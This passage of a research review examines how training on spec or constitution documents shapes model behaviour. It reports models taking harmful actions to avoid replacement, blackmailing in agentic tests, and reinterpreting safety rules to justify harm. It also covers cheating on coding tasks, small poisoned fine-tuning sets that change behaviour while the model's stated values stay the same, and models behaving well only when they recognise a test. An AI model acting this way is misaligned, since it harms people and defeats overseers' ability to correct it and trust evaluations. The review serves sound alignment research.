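*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that isolates the effect of training a model on documents discussing its spec, the developer's description of how the model should behave. In the paper's method, a base model is first trained on these documents and then fine-tuned on conversations that follow the spec. The documents are meant to explain why the model should behave as the conversations show.

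The researchers wrote two specs that recommended the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but explained them differently. One spec's reason was to favour affordable things, and the other's was to favour American things. The researchers trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the affordability copy tended to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the American copy took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

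The conversations fitted both values equally well, just as the training levels in CoinRun fitted both seeking the coin and running right. The cause of the difference must therefore lie in the documents. But they could have produced it in two ways. They might have changed what the model learned from the conversations about cheese, or they might have made it more pro-American before it saw any cheese. To separate these, we need four versions of the model and this sum:

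interaction = *T*(both) − *T*(cheese only) − *T*(documents only) + *T*(neither)

Here *T* is how strongly a version of the model shows the value. Suppose the pro-American score is 40% with neither kind of training, 50% with only the cheese training, 55% with only the documents, and 70% with both. The documents add 15 points without the cheese training and 20 points with it. Only the 5-point difference is evidence that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese training.

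Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, calculated this for both values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the effect was 16 points for America, but there was no sign of an effect for affordability. The researchers couldn't copy the original experiment exactly and ran each version only once. Even so, documents seem able to change what a model learns from ambiguous examples, but not reliably.

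Li and colleagues got stronger results in a more practical experiment. They wrote a spec about self-preservation, which explains how fear of being shut down can distort a model's judgement and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters in agentic scenarios that revealed a company might replace the models. Training on both the documents and conversations that followed the spec cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other. Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, cut it to 48% and 14%. Baines and colleagues got similar figures when they retested the released models.

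The documents may help less as the amount of other training grows. When Li and colleagues trained the newer Qwen model on up to 80,000 conversations with written reasoning, it did about as well without the documents as with them. Both versions had almost stopped misbehaving, so a harder test might still show a difference.

They also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and a third divided them into many more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but explanations were better at preventing models from reinterpreting their safety rules to justify doing harm. In the older Qwen model, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with the extra rules. In the newer one, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with the extra rules. This fits what Anthropic found about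 reasons, although the results come from only two models of the same family.

### Why do the results differ?

The four main studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison.

| Study | What the model read | What training came next | Largest change away from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | AI systems making good choices | General and safety training | 34% to 9% on multiple-choice questions |
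| OpenAI | The same documents | Reasoning tasks, no safety training | No consistent change in agentic tests |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Constitution documents and stories | General conversations | Blackmail from 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | Discussions of a spec | Conversations that follow the spec | Harmful actions from 68% to 5% |

The **amount** of document training probably doesn't explain OpenAI's result. In their comparison of different amounts of fine-tuning, Li and colleagues used only 41 million tokens of documents, about an eighth of what OpenAI used, and the documents still helped. Baines and colleagues varied the number of document tokens from 1 million to 1 billion and found that this usually mattered less than the content of the fine-tuning data.

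The researchers tested later training more thoroughly than anyone else has. In their invented world, a model assigns crews to trading voyages. Under the Charter, only qualified crews can work, and those with the fewest voyages that year go first. A rival rule gives the work to the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the Charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both rules choose the same crew. When they tested it on cases where the rules disagree, it followed the Charter 90% of the time.

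They then repeated the fine-tuning, but changed 164 of the examples (2%) so that the work went to the cheapest crew, in violation of the Charter. The model now followed the Charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the Charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as the first version did, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

The model was less easily swayed than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fit both rules equally well and gave no evidence about which one the developers wanted. The only evidence in the fine-tuning came from the 164 examples, all of which favoured the cheapest crew. The result is still worrying for developers, who can't check every example and may reward bad conduct by mistake. Documents did give some protection in the experiment on self-preservation. When Baines and colleagues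 reversed 2% of the conversations, harmful actions rose from 6% to 31% in the older Qwen model, compared with 65% in a version trained without the documents. When they reversed 20%, the combined benefit of the documents and good conversations disappeared.

The method of training matters too. In a version of Gemma 4 that didn't reason before answering, the Charter documents raised Charter-following by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning but by only 8 points after RL on the same kind of ambiguous task. When the model did reason, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The smaller gain after RL may help explain why the effect of the documents faded at OpenAI, where the models went through a lot of RL unrelated to good conduct. At Anthropic, by contrast, the RL supported the documents. Nobody has yet tested the same documents with both kinds of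 RL.

A model's **existing associations** can also stop the documents from working. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tried to keep a model from becoming broadly misaligned when it learns to cheat on programming tasks. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents presenting such cheating as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The model came to agree, and defended the view in debates. But after RL taught it to cheat, its average misalignment score was between 0.37 and 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in runs without the documents. Putting a similar message in the prompt during RL, a form of inoculation prompting, did prevent the misalignment.

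In another experiment, Jose and Stastny used documents that linked cheating with particular ethical opinions previously unrelated to it. Models that later learned to cheat adopted those opinions. They conclude that documents can add a new association but don't easily override an old one, such as the link between cheating and being untrustworthy. This conclusion fits the cheese experiment, since people don't usually connect cream cheese with patriotism or thrift. It is less clear that it fits Anthropic's results, because a model trained on science fiction has already encountered the idea that an AI will fight to survive.

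The kind of document probably matters, but nobody has compared the companies' documents in one model. Anthropic found that documents resembling ordinary web text worked best among those it tried. Google DeepMind's researchers got nothing useful from midtraining for weeks. They think it helped to explain the traits more fully, including how to weigh one against another, instead of writing a short list, but they didn't test this separately.

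In one experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of their Charter's seven clauses out of the fine-tuning. The documents raised the larger model's compliance with those two clauses from 19% to 53%. The gain was smaller when the documents only described the clauses and gave no examples of anyone applying them. That difference matters because developers hope that documents will cover situations for which they can't write examples.

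The evidence conflicts on whether the good documents need to come early in training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding them only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as including them throughout, with misalignment rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively. But in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found that early training was essential for improving a model's choices in moral dilemmas it had never seen. Its choices improved when they inserted short first-person moral reflections into about a tenth of the pre-training documents for a model with 3 billion parameters. A model that read the same reflections only at the end of pre-training didn't improve on the dilemmas, though it became at least as good as the first model at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The late documents in *Alignment Pretraining*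 may have worked because they so closely resembled the test questions.

**Distance from the training data** has some direct support as an explanation. OpenAI gave the same three models nearer and more distant tests, and the differences between the models faded on the more distant ones. Distance can't be the whole explanation, since Anthropic's advice conversations and stories were also far from the blackmail test. The choice of test may account for some of the remaining disagreement. Blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's documents about well-behaved AI helped, and Anthropic's most impressive figures for documents also come from that test.

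Some of the differences may be due to settings and luck. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model an invented word for a special context in which AI systems may misbehave. They used that word in the prompts while training the model on risky advice, and left it out afterwards. In a model with 120 billion parameters, this reduced misaligned answers from 41% to 17% on questions unlike the training data. The result didn't carry over reliably to the 30-billion and 550-billion-parameter models in the same family. If a research group can't be sure of repeating its own result in its next model, another company's failure to repeat it shouldn't surprise us.

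### Have the models just learned to recognise tests?

Anthropic's explanation of its results starts from the idea that the model mistook the blackmail scenario for the opening of a story. Training on ethical dilemmas may instead have taught the model to see the scenario as an alignment test. Under either explanation, it would stop blackmailing people in the test, but under the second it might still blackmail them when it believed the situation was real.

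Kutasov and colleagues used models whose pre-training was complete before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the models couldn't have read about it. But a model could still recognise that it was being tested without having read about that particular test. The automated audits are also tests, so the improvement on them doesn't rule this out. OpenAI says that its own study didn't control for this possibility, and many of the study's documents were about AI systems under observation.

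The closest thing to a direct test is a comparison of two of Anthropic's released models. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios that resembled the test, and Opus 4.5 instead on conversations about problems with a convenient but unethical solution. The commentary *Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5* reports that when Anthropic weakened the internal activity connected with recognising tests, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more, while Opus 4.5's behaviour hardly changed.

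We should expect this result if training on material similar to the test had taught Sonnet 4.5 to behave well partly because it recognised tests, and the conversations had given Opus 4.5 a more general reason to do so. The result is the best evidence so far against the rival interpretation of the advice results. But the two models differ in size and in much of their training. Opus 4.5 also mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did, so the new training hadn't made it less aware of being tested. The intervention reduced these mentions but didn't eliminate them, so some awareness may have remained.

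A cleaner experiment would use two models that Kutasov and colleagues already trained from Sonnet 4. One learned from 85 million tokens of scenarios like the test and the other from 3 million tokens of advice, and they scored about the same on the test. If weakening the models' ability to recognise tests brought back blackmail only in the model trained on scenarios, the advice must have taught more than how to recognise a test. If it brought back blackmail in both, the improvement would be much less valuable than it looks.

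### What connects knowing a value with acting on it?

Kutasov and colleagues say that several of their findings are "empirical observations without complete mechanistic explanations". They don't fully understand why documents about the constitution work better than conversations with the same content. They hypothesize that models have learned to absorb facts from documents, whereas a conversation may teach a model only that assistants say such things. They also don't know why RL improved the models' memory of the constitution without improving their answers to open questions about values.

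Google DeepMind's researchers also found that their early models could list the traits they had read about but didn't reliably show them in conversation. When the researchers tried to teach a trait directly through examples, the models sometimes overdid it. For example, a model trained on many sensible requests for clarification began asking for clarification of "What is 1+1?"

A model may fail to act on the values it has read about because it doesn't take what it read to be about itself. Kutasov and colleagues found that their models, and even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. On the persona account, the documents would describe a character that the model knows well but doesn't fully play. Minder and colleagues have some experimental evidence for this. They got the full benefit of their moral reflections only when post-training used answers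 written in the same character. When they used ordinary answers from public datasets, much of the connection was lost and the benefit shrank.

This suggests a measurement that developers could make before looking at any blackmail scores. They could train several models on the same constitution documents, then train each on a different kind of conversation, and record how far each model's account of its own values differs from its account of Claude's. If identifying with the character is what makes a model act on the values it has learned, the models with the smallest gap should behave best in agentic tests, even when all of them can recite the constitution equally well. If the gap made no difference, researchers would have to look for another cause, perhaps how easily the model retrieves a value during a task.
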